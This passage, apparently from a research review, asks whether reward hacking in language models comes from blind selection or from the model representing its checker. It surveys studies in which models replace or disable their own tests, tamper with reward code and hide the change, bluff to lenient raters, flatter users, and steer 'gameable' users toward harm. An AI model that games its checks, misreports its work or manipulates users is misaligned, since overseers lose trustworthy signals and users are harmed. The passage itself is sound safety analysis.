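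The programming result is better supported but still has problems. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, but they did not rerun the experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that raters would write. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles easy inputs will pass many easy tests, whoever writes them. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test score correlated with raters' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

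The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made raters rely more on their tests. Chandna and colleagues point out that the length limit may have favoured dense code, so the apparent obfuscation may not have been deliberate.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received a perfect rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Here too, a model could learn these habits simply because they won approval.

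### Models that could replace their own tests

An exploit that changes the checker seems more likely to depend on information about it than a misleading argument does, since the argument leaves the checker unchanged. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes language models trained in four environments with loopholes. The exploits they learned differ in how much information they require. Copying text to raise an automatic metric requires only text to copy, and exaggerating how often one's answers are correct can be a fixed habit. But to manipulate an exposed score field, a model has to find the field, and to appear safe only in test-like situations, it has to detect something that marks a situation as a test.

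Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied small models that could alter the tests for their own programs. They used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and a version of Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems. Both models came out before developers routinely trained on automatically checked answers, so any exploits were unlikely to be left over from such training. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models never saw the tests, and nobody prompted them to interfere, but a model could replace the real test routine by including its own in its answer.

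Both models went through three phases, in each of five runs:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but the replacements usually contained real checks that the model's own program failed.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they went back to replacing the tests, now with routines that checked nothing and reported success. These exploits soon dominated.

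Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking, but the examples they print look much like the tests that programmers ordinarily write alongside their code, so the models may have been imitating good practice. Selection could then explain the later phases. Self-written tests that can fail lower the model's reward, so training makes them rarer, while tests that cannot fail get the full reward and spread once the model happens to write a few. Checking this would require knowing how often tests that cannot fail already appeared in the first steps.

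Wu and Tang suggest that the models' honest attempts in the middle phase refined their understanding of what would pass. That is possible, but the three phases could have occurred without it.

The return to exploits depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to exploits, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, still did. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models returned to exploits sooner under lower caps, as expected if exploits grow faster when few other rollouts pass. The cap didn't change the tests or what the models could find out about them. But reducing honest reward would also have helped an exploit that relied on knowledge of the tests, so the experiment is better evidence about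 when exploits return than about whether they need that knowledge.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed the ability to alter the tests, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. Models that had never had that ability solved 15.2% and 6.8%. It would be useful to know whether the exploiting models would have gone back to solving problems if told they could no longer alter the tests.

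### What the "shortcut" signal measures

Wu and Tang also looked for three concepts in the models' internal activity, which they called shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences in which one sentence expressed the concept and the other did not. They averaged the difference in the network's activity across 60 of these pairs to get a direction for the concept, and kept the other 20 to test it. A rollout's score for a concept measures how far the network's activity during the rollout points in that direction.

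The shortcut score rose with the exploits and stayed steady in models that couldn't alter their tests. It separated exploits from other rollouts with an AUC of 97.0, so a random exploit would outscore a random other rollout about 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and coding style reached AUCs of only 51 to 57, where guessing gives 50. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed largely flat in Llama, and the deception score rose modestly in both. Wu and Tang take these results to suggest that the models represent the exploits mainly as opportunistic shortcuts, and less as deliberate or evaluator-aware strategy.

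A model with a high shortcut score may still be using information about its checker, so the score doesn't support the selection-only explanation. In one published shortcut pair, both sentences mention a metric that rewards closing support tickets, but one speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything and the other plans to fix the underlying problem. Another pair does the same with an evaluator that checks for keywords. Subtracting one sentence from the other removes much of what they share, including the description of the check, and leaves roughly the difference between exploiting a check and respecting its purpose. A model could score highly on this direction because it was using what it knew about the tests.

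The evaluation-awareness pairs have the opposite problem. They contrast a speaker who feels tested or observed with one who is absorbed in the task. A model can replace a test routine without representing that it is being observed, so we can't tell from a weak score whether the model represented the routine.

The directions may also work poorly on code, because Wu and Tang deliberately built them from sentences about other subjects. For each concept, the directions sorted all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but those pairs used the same kind of sentence. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for evaluation awareness are highly sensitive to prompt format and fail to generalise when researchers transplant the format. Llama's flat score would be more informative if the same direction had detected evaluation awareness in a programming task where the model clearly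 had it.

It is also somewhat unclear when Wu and Tang measured the activity. For a later experiment, they describe measuring it at the last token of the prompt. At that point, all rollouts on the same prompt have the same activity, so the score could not distinguish between them. If they instead measured it after the model had written its program, the shortcut score may reflect an exploit already in the program rather than a state that helped produce it.

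Interventions are more informative about causes. When Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction while the models were writing their rollouts, the final exploit rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama. So the direction probably played some part, but the models could still learn to exploit the tests often without it. Reducing the reward for rollouts with high shortcut scores lowered the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%, but this method only requires the score to be a good detector. Penalties from an outside AI judge with no access to the models' internal activity lowered the rates nearly as much, to 31.6% and 23.6%.

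Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, warn that vague concepts and too few causal interventions lead researchers to read too much into what models do. The warning applies here, since removing the evaluation-awareness direction would have been a more relevant test than tracking its score. Beigi and colleagues found contrary evidence in a larger model, where removing directions linked to judging programs, predicting what the tests accept and reasoning about exploits reduced exploits by 26 percentage points.

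### When the exploit depends on the checker's name

A similar experiment by ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, shows more clearly what information the exploit used. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on programming problems where it could replace the function that checked its answers. The model exploited this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training, and exploited it in about 79% afterwards.

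The prompt mentioned the checking function by name but did not tell the model that it could replace the function. The name was always the same during training, but the exploit still worked in the final evaluation, where the researchers picked names at random from a list of ten similar ones. The model must therefore have been using the name in the prompt, which is information about the checker. By the definition used here, it had a representation of the checker, though possibly a very small one. It could have learned to write its own version of whatever function the prompt mentions as the check, without any information about why this works. *Photuris* fireflies, which match their answer to the male's signal, may need only a similar rule.

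Taken strictly, the selection-only explanation therefore fails for this exploit. Selection may still have produced the rule, since replacing the function earned reward and its name was in every prompt.

In another 14% of cases, the trained model wrote a correct program and replaced the checking function anyway. It had nothing to gain from this if it could tell that its program would pass, which suggests that replacing the function was a habit. The result doesn't prove this, because the model might have been unsure and replaced the function as a precaution.

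The researchers also used a detector that made no mistakes to remove from training every rollout that had passed only by replacing the function. Exploits still rose to 0.9%. Rollouts that replaced the function but also contained a correct program stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so replacing the function could keep spreading even though training never rewarded a rollout that needed the replacement to pass.

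## Rare and multi-step exploits

Training can only reinforce an exploit that appears in a rollout. Before training, the small model in *Steering RL Training* replaced or tried to replace its checking function in roughly one answer in 1,100, which was frequent enough for the exploit to take over within 80 to 100 training steps. Many conceivable exploits are much rarer, and some require several steps that earn no reward until the last one succeeds. A model that knew how its checker worked might go straight to such an exploit, whereas selection depends on the exploit first occurring by chance.

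### Why one success may not be enough

If an exploit has probability p in each rollout, the chance that N rollouts contain it at least once is

> 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An exploit that occurs once in a million rollouts has a 63% chance of appearing in a run of a million, and a 95% chance in a run of three million. Experiments are usually much smaller. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, averaging about 59,000 rollouts each. A run of that size would have only a 6% chance of containing the exploit.

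A single success doesn't make an exploit common. Suppose an exploit initially succeeds once in a million rollouts, and each success doubles its probability. The first success takes a million rollouts on average, the second another 500,000, the third another 250,000, and so on, for a total of about two million. If each success raises the probability by only 10%, the total is about 11 million. Both figures are optimistic, because hundreds of thousands of other rollouts change the same parameters between successes and may make the exploit rarer again.

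Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often an exploit has to succeed before it spreads. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with all reward coming from an AI judge that compared its answers with a reference. Such judges accept some absurd answers, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of the 174,760 answers the model wrote before training belonged to any of 14 known families of absurd answers. When they trained a version of the model with no planted exploits against a vulnerable judge, 5 of 76,800 rollouts contained an answer from these families, and none of the families spread.

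The researchers then planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by absurd ones so that each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Exploits took off in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these models. In all 12, the first to take off had the highest product of its frequency in the model's answers before training and the judge's acceptance rate. Choosing the exploit by acceptance rate alone would have been right in only six. The exploits that took off had received between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they did, though some of those rewards came while the exploits were already growing.

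The number of successes needed varies. At its starting rate, the exploit in *Steering RL Training* would have appeared only about 20 times before it took over. That experiment used a different training set-up with a much higher learning rate, which may partly explain the low number. Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate doesn't guarantee an earlier takeover.

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, exploits increased rapidly in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. GRPO gives passes more weight when they are rare, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

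An exploit can also disappear before training has reinforced it enough. In one run with only two planted exploits, the judge accepted one on 90% of problems and the other on 61%. The less reliable exploit started out more common, and by the time it took over, the model had stopped producing the more reliable one. In three similar runs, the more reliable exploit survived and eventually replaced the other.

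The experiment is good evidence for selection without representation. The researchers set the starting frequencies of the tricks without regard to which ones worked on which judge, then trained copies of the same model against different judges. One judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, and exploits spread in all three runs that used it on hard problems. A closely related judge accepted the brace on only 13%, and an exploit spread in one run out of three. Since the models started out the same, the difference had to come through the scores. The model might have formed some representation of its judge during training, but it would hardly need one to write a brace.

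### Exploits with several steps

Suppose an exploit takes five steps, and the model takes each one independently in 5% of rollouts. All five then occur together in about one rollout in 3.2 million. If each step earns reward by itself, the model can learn them one at a time. Each step takes about 20 rollouts to appear, so learning all five takes about 100 rollouts.

That assumes one success is enough to learn a step. The table also covers the case where learning a step takes 200 successes and the probability stays the same until then.

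| Successes needed | Only the complete exploit earns reward | Every step earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 million rollouts | 100 rollouts |
| 200 | 640 million rollouts | 20,000 rollouts |

Selection can build a multi-step exploit gradually if partial versions of it earn reward. A hurried rater may approve a bluff slightly more often if it includes an invented quotation, and more often still if it gives a page number, so selection can favor each addition in turn. A test suite that gives reward only when every test passes doesn't allow this, because an agent that has found the test files but not yet altered them scores 0, the same as an agent that never looked.

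Legitimate solutions have the same problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) examines programming tasks on which no rollout passes every test, so rewarding only a perfect score gives training nothing to reinforce. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only perfect scores, and after a while the model suddenly learned to solve the tasks. Partial credit could make exploits learnable in the same way. A program that copies the expected output of one test would get a small reward, and the model could then learn to copy the output of a second test.

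Easier tasks can also provide the intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a very simple language model trained to follow a path through a network of points. Training scored only final answers, but the model provably learned to trace the path point by point if enough of the examples had short paths. Learning becomes infeasible as that share approaches zero. By analogy, a model that is trained on some checks it can fool in one step might learn parts of a five-step exploit.

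Some steps of an exploit earn reward for unrelated reasons. An agent that repairs software benefits from listing files, reading tests and editing configuration, so training on honest repairs makes these steps common. An exploit that combines them may then need only one unusual step. For example, Wu and Tang's models already wrote their own test routines before they learned to write tests that could not fail.

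### Wolves with sniper rifles

These details matter because an exploit's high score does not show that training will eventually produce it. A well-known objection to predicting exploits from their scores alone imagines a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little else about animals. The gunsmith reasons that a wolf with a sniper rifle would hunt far better than other wolves, and predicts that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. The prediction fails because no sequence of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle, even though the rifle would be an advantage.

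A video game might have a glitch that awards a million points to a player who makes 300 exact moves in a row. Even an agent with a 50% chance of getting each move right would complete the sequence only about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts. In any realistic amount of training, the agent will go on playing normally, and the million points won't affect what it learns.

The objection also applies to the view that training will produce a reward-seeking model because such a model would score best.

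If researchers have already observed an exploit, a path to it must have existed, but it may or may not have involved knowledge of the checker. Sampling from the model before training can help show which. If the exploit already appears occasionally, selection can reinforce it, even if nobody knows what inside the model produces it. If it never appears in 100,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, and selection would need either a large training run or intermediate steps to reach it.

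### A ladder of exploits

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of intermediate steps by training a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits. The model first learned to agree with users' political views and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to tamper with.

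The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those, it also altered tests to hide the change. A model not trained on earlier exploits never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. If that model's true rate was below 3 in 100,000, training on earlier exploits made tampering at least 45 times as common.

The tampering rate of one in 730 is low, but higher than the starting rate in *Steering RL Training*. The two experiments used very different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that further training could have made tampering common.

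Training had never rewarded tampering, so selection for tampering can't explain these 45 cases. Something carried over from the earlier exploits. The model also had to find the code that computed its reward and change the right part, so it was using information about the checker.

### Giving models the exploits in advance

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to exploit its programming tests. They helped the model find the exploits. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described them, and in another, the model first trained on documents about them.

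Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* says that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find exploits without such help. If so, the exploits were probably too rare in those models and tasks for selection to find them in the available training. The help also makes the experiment a poor test of selection alone, because it gave the model information about how to defeat its tests.

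In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported a replication with openly available models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems with three loopholes. A model could end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to anything, or alter the test framework's report.

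When the prompt described the loopholes and included a request not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When the models' only information about the loopholes came from roughly 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts, the two Olmo models learned to exploit them but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Even for Olmo, the researchers had to encourage exploration by sampling more rollouts per problem and loosening the limit on how much one update can raise an output's probability.

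The articles had a small effect on behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Models trained on them mentioned the specific loopholes in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But when the prompt didn't describe the loopholes, the trained models used them very rarely, and the original models never did. Training on the articles apparently made use of the loopholes just common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify, at least in Olmo.

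In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, by contrast, both GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 found exploits through reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints. GPT-OSS-120b was one of the models that had failed to learn from the articles in the replication. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments and a curriculum that encouraged exploration, which may have made the first successes much more likely. Kimi still never found an exploit in one environment, which involved repairing software. How hard an exploit is to find therefore depends on both the model and the task, and the difficulty Anthropic reported does not apply to every model and task.

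### Choosing one action at a time

Selection can also operate within a rollout. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had an agent propose four or eight actions at every turn, and a second model chose one to carry out. This applies best-of-n to each action instead of the finished output.

In principle, such a method could make multi-step exploits much more likely. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one proposal has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of eight. If the selector always chose the step when it appeared, all five steps of the earlier example would occur together in about one rollout in 230, instead of one in 3.2 million.

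Bhandari and colleagues checked whether exploits became more common with selection on 89 command-line tasks. An AI judge labelled 17 of the 2,300 passing attempts as exploits. These made up 4 of the 430 passing attempts without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with it (0.7%), which is not a significant difference. With so few exploits, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

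It is also weak evidence about selection on a flawed check. The selector was instructed to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress, and it chose before anyone ran the action. Passing the final tests therefore gave an exploit no advantage unless the exploit also looked like progress when the selector chose.

In one case, selection put together a multi-step exploit. The agent proposed trying to reach the benchmark's public code repository, and the selector chose this because the code there probably defined the expected answer. Over the next few turns, it kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the official solution. Selection produced this exploit only because the selector itself used information about what the tests would accept.

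### What larger runs can do

Someone who favours the selection-only explanation can reply that commercial training runs are very large. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, exploits took over earlier when more rollouts were sampled per problem, which gives this reply some support. Sampling more rollouts doesn't require the model to know anything about its checker, so the explanation still holds where more rollouts are enough to produce the exploit.

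But a larger run helps much less with long exploits. Each additional step with a 5% probability makes the complete exploit 20 times rarer, so a run 1,000 times larger makes up for only about two more steps. If the intermediate steps earn no reward, no realistic run would find the 300 moves in the video game.

Agents can also try many things within a single rollout. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. The models that exploited this often began only after several games, and then almost always did it again. Their parameters did not change between games, so, like *Portia*, they had to register what had worked to repeat it. Trying many things within a rollout makes rare exploits easier to find, but by a different process from the one in the replicator equation.

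### Habits that carry over

An exploit that is rare on one task may become common if a model learns something similar on an easier task. Deng and colleagues studied a set of problems where a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they became dominant, probably because hard-coding works the same way on every problem, whereas a lucky mistake on one problem is little help with the next.

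To predict when exploits would take over, the researchers built a simulator that tracks how often each problem gets a correct answer, an exploit or something else. It also estimates how rewards on one problem affect behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the typical takeover time in a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11%. The simulator has no variable for the model's knowledge of its tests, but as with Beam's predictions, its success doesn't rule out that such knowledge affected those frequencies.

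The selection-only explanation fits well when a model carries over a habit, such as hard-coding values, to new tasks. If the model instead learns to find out how it is scored on each new task and look for a weakness, selection produced that tendency, but the resulting exploits depend on a representation of the checker.

Yudelson and Ivanov's models seem to have learned mostly habits. They attempted exploits much more often in unfamiliar environments than they had before training, but they tended to try their first idea and then stop. In a maze task, they rarely searched for the file that computed their reward, although they exploited it when they found it. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to get reward. Some of those tricks still use information about the particular checker, as when a model reads a test file and returns the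 expected answers.

### Ready-made tricks

A language model may not have to discover an exploit by chance, because it can learn one in earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles that require a model to combine several numbers to reach a target. The model could rewrite both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit this access.

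The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including some in which o4-mini couldn't solve the puzzle and disabled or altered the test instead. These exploits made up about 1.2% of the examples. After fine-tuning, several models that had not previously learned to exploit the test did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually used exploits on 96% of puzzles. Others did not, and Llama 3.1 8B's exploit rate stayed close to zero.

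The examples may also have influenced which exploit the models learned. The model that reached 96% almost always disabled the test. A smaller model that had found its exploit without any examples left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. Changing the target seems easier to find by chance, since the model already edits that file and often has an expression that gives the wrong number. But the two models differed in size as well as training, so the difference in exploits may not be due to the examples.

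Selection alone can still explain an exploit if the model learned the trick as a habit from earlier text. Many ordinary programs end with a command that exits and reports success. A model used to writing that command might put it where it stops the program before the tests run, and training would reinforce it. But the model may also have learned from pretraining text that a test framework treats this exit as a pass, and may use that knowledge when writing code. The exploit would then depend on a representation of the checker acquired in pretraining. The articles in the replication described the loopholes as ways to defeat tests, so they could have taught either the habit or the knowledge.

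### Plans that leave out the checker

The figure of one in 3.2 million assumed that the five steps were independent, but they rarely are when a model plans. If a model has a 5% chance of starting a plan and then an 80% chance of taking each of the other four steps, it completes the exploit in about one rollout in 49. Planning therefore removes much of the difficulty with multi-step exploits.

Planning requires the model to represent a goal and ways of reaching it, but it need not represent the checker. In one task from Bhandari and colleagues, an agent had to repair a broken compiler for the OCaml programming language. In three passing attempts, it downloaded the official source code and copied the one-line repair. The AI judge counted this as an exploit because the agent was supposed to work out the repair itself, and the tests could not detect the copying. Every step would make sense for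 an agent whose only goal was a working compiler, even if it had no information about the tests.

Selection could make plans like this more common even if the model had no representation of the checker, but it would explain less of the result. The model's general ability to pursue goals would have put the steps together, and training would only have made the model more likely to use that ability this way.

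Other plans do need information about the checker. In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, each test was a command that signalled success when it finished. The researchers had varied the tests so that no single exploit would work on all of them. GPT-OSS-120b sometimes replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always signalled success. It would be strange for an agent to do this without any information about how the tests reported their results.

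## Exploits aimed at a particular checker

GPT-OSS-120b's dummy program used information about the tests, but it would have fooled any test of that kind, so the model could use it without distinguishing between them. Other exploits are targeted, meaning that a model uses them on checkers they fool and withholds them from others. For example, a bluff is targeted if the model bluffs to hurried raters but admits to careful ones that it couldn't find the answer. If the model bluffs to everyone, the bluff is not targeted, even if only hurried raters believe it.

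Exploits aimed at a particular checker are harder to explain by selection alone, for a different reason than rare exploits are. A long enough training run may find a rare exploit, but no amount of training can make a model's answers vary with the checker unless the model gets information about the checker. Barnyard grass came to look like rice without any information about who was weeding it, so it looks the same to every farmer.

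To show that an exploit is targeted, one has to change only the checker and keep the question the same. If experts ask harder questions than novices, for example, a model that bluffs on questions that are hard for it would bluff more to experts even if it did not respond to who was asking.

### Novices and experts

Suppose experts do 90% of checks and reject every bluff, while novices do the other 10% and accept every bluff. Honest answers pass 40% of the time with either group. The table shows how often three policies pass.

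| Policy | With experts | With novices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluff | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Always answer honestly | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Bluff only to novices | 40% | 100% | 46% |

If the model can't tell novices from experts, training removes the bluffs, because honest answers pass four times as often as bluffs. Bluffing only to novices does best, but selection favours this only if the model can already tell them apart from experts. Training can then link that distinction to bluffing, as in the earlier example of rushed raters.

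Imperfect information about the checker can be enough. A bluff beats an honest answer when the checker is more than 40% likely to be a novice. Since experts do nine times as many checks, a cue must be more than six times as common among novices as among experts for bluffing on it to help. If 60% of novices and 5% of experts misspell a word, a model that bluffs only to people who misspell words passes 41.8% of the time, slightly more often than an honest one. If 20% of experts misspell words too, it passes 36.4% of the time, less often than an honest one. The cue has to be stronger when novices are rarer, and if they did only 2% of the checks, it would have to be about 33 times as common among them as among experts.

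Even with a perfect cue, training may take a long time to produce targeting. Suppose the model starts by bluffing to everyone 10% of the time. One parameter controls its overall tendency to bluff, and another adds an extra tendency when an internal state indicates a novice. Most bluffs go to experts and fail, so the ordinary gradient at first lowers the overall tendency faster than it raises the extra tendency for novices. The model's rate of bluffing to novices falls to about 1.7% before it starts to rise. At the low point, only about one answer in 600 is a bluff to a novice, and a developer who stopped training there would probably think the model was honest.

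### Three things a model might track

A model that adapts to its checker might be responding to a cue in the text, to what the checker can verify, or to how its own training works. All three can produce the same answers during training but different answers afterwards. For example, if an expert misspells words as novices do but mentions having read the whole story twice, a model that responds to misspellings might treat the expert as a novice, while a model that responds to what the checker can verify might not.

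| What the model tracks | When it bluffs | What it does with this expert |
|---|---|---|
| A cue in the text | When the person misspells words | Bluffs |
| What this person can verify | When the person is unlikely to know the story | Answers honestly |
| How its own training works | When it expects a bluff to earn reward in training | Depends on what it believes about how training will score the answer |

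All three count as representing the checker if the behaviour depends on them, but they require very different amounts of knowledge. A cue can work even if the model has no information about why it works. To track what a person can verify, the model has to combine facts about the person with facts about the question.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment much like the example of novices and experts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist, and each user described a problem such as gambling, smoking or theft. The prompt also included notes on the user's age, job, history and character.

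A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training then used the top sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful thing they wanted to do. The notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

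When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. None of the users could see the error, so the model could lie to all of them about the booking without targeting particular users.

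Williams and colleagues tested whether the model used what it had read about gullible people to work out whom to target. They made the users' favourite colour the only difference between the groups, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. They suggest that calling a user gullible may make the model more careful at first, which would slow its discovery of harmful replies that earn reward.

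Nothing a model reads about people would suggest that those who like red reward bad advice. The association must have come from the scores, so a cue in the text is enough to explain this result. The result is good evidence that selection can produce an exploit aimed at particular people without the model understanding them, much as selection could have given *Photuris* fireflies a different answer for each prey species.

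Two other versions left out the notes. In one, the opening messages made the groups hard to tell apart, and the model distinguished them poorly with one reply but well with two. In the other, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn about users only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. This requires the model to detect how a person reacted, as *Portia* does with other spiders, but not why.

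In all these variations, including the one with favourite colours, half of the users were gameable, and a group that large is much easier to target than a small minority. In the example of novices and experts, if novices did half of the checks, bluffing to everyone would pass 50% of the time and beat honesty without any cue. The variations therefore don't show that the model could find a 2% minority from subtle signs, though it did find one when the notes described the relevant trait outright.

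Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning of a model trained with 10% gameable users. It had not written out any reasoning during training, so they asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad and keep questioning its own motives. They gave it two versions of the notes on a restaurant owner who was addicted to methamphetamine and thinking of using it again to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy" and told him to take the drug. It planned to warn him about relapsing when the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

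In the first case, the reasoning reads like a plan to please this person. But the model had learned the behaviour without writing any reasoning, so it may have been justifying advice it would have given anyway. The researchers found that the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. They call this motivated reasoning and warn against treating it as the cause of the advice. When they confronted the model about tailoring its advice, it usually refused to continue or admitted doing so. The admissions are also weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the model to agree with people.

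Paid raters are harder to target than users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about which rater will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in what they write, and some chatbots also store notes about them.

### Flattery matched to the user

Agreeing with a user's views is a milder form of tailoring. It is aimed at the checker if users' ratings train the model, as the thumbs-up signal did for GPT-4o. If another AI scores the answers, the user's views don't necessarily indicate anything about the checker.

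*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how a simple statement of opinion affects models. When users stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Users' claimed level of expertise (beginner, intermediate or advanced) made a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

These models seem to have responded to the opinion in the text, not to what the user could verify. A model that agreed only when it expected the user not to catch it should have agreed less with advanced users. But advanced users are also more likely to be right, which is a reason to agree with them more, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

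A model has to infer more to match views that a user never states. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. Models then explained political topics with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference overall. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from them, its explanations scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it couldn't. Matching views in this way requires the model to infer a person's politics from conversations that may be about other things, but it doesn't require any information about how that person rates answers.

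Jain and colleagues also asked models for advice about conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly. Adding a stored profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro fail to point this out an estimated 45 percentage points more often, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. But some of this flattery isn't tailored to the user, since conversations unrelated to the user also raised the failure rate, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini.

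More recent work better separates the effect of tailoring from the effect of extra text. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each for a particular fictional user and designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Putting that user's profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, while another user's profile changed it very little. The matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

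The researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so a matching profile could also have made the user's claim seem more plausible. The models might then have been responding to apparent evidence rather than to what the user wanted to hear.

Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed very open to it. This result comes closest, among those on flattery, to showing that models track how a person will react. But the two groups of messages also differed in other ways, and models could respond to an unreceptive tone in the text without predicting the user's reaction.

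Selection can spread matched flattery only if checkers reward it, and they don't always. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined which answers people had preferred in existing datasets. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena often preferred the more validating answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters from five countries slightly favored the less validating answer.

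AI judges can also reward flattery. The same researchers used GRPO to train a small Llama model against 20 pairs of rubrics. The first rubric in each pair emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the second emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first rubric had produced more inappropriate agreement than the second in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The researchers had chosen these values to make a judge favour flattery, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

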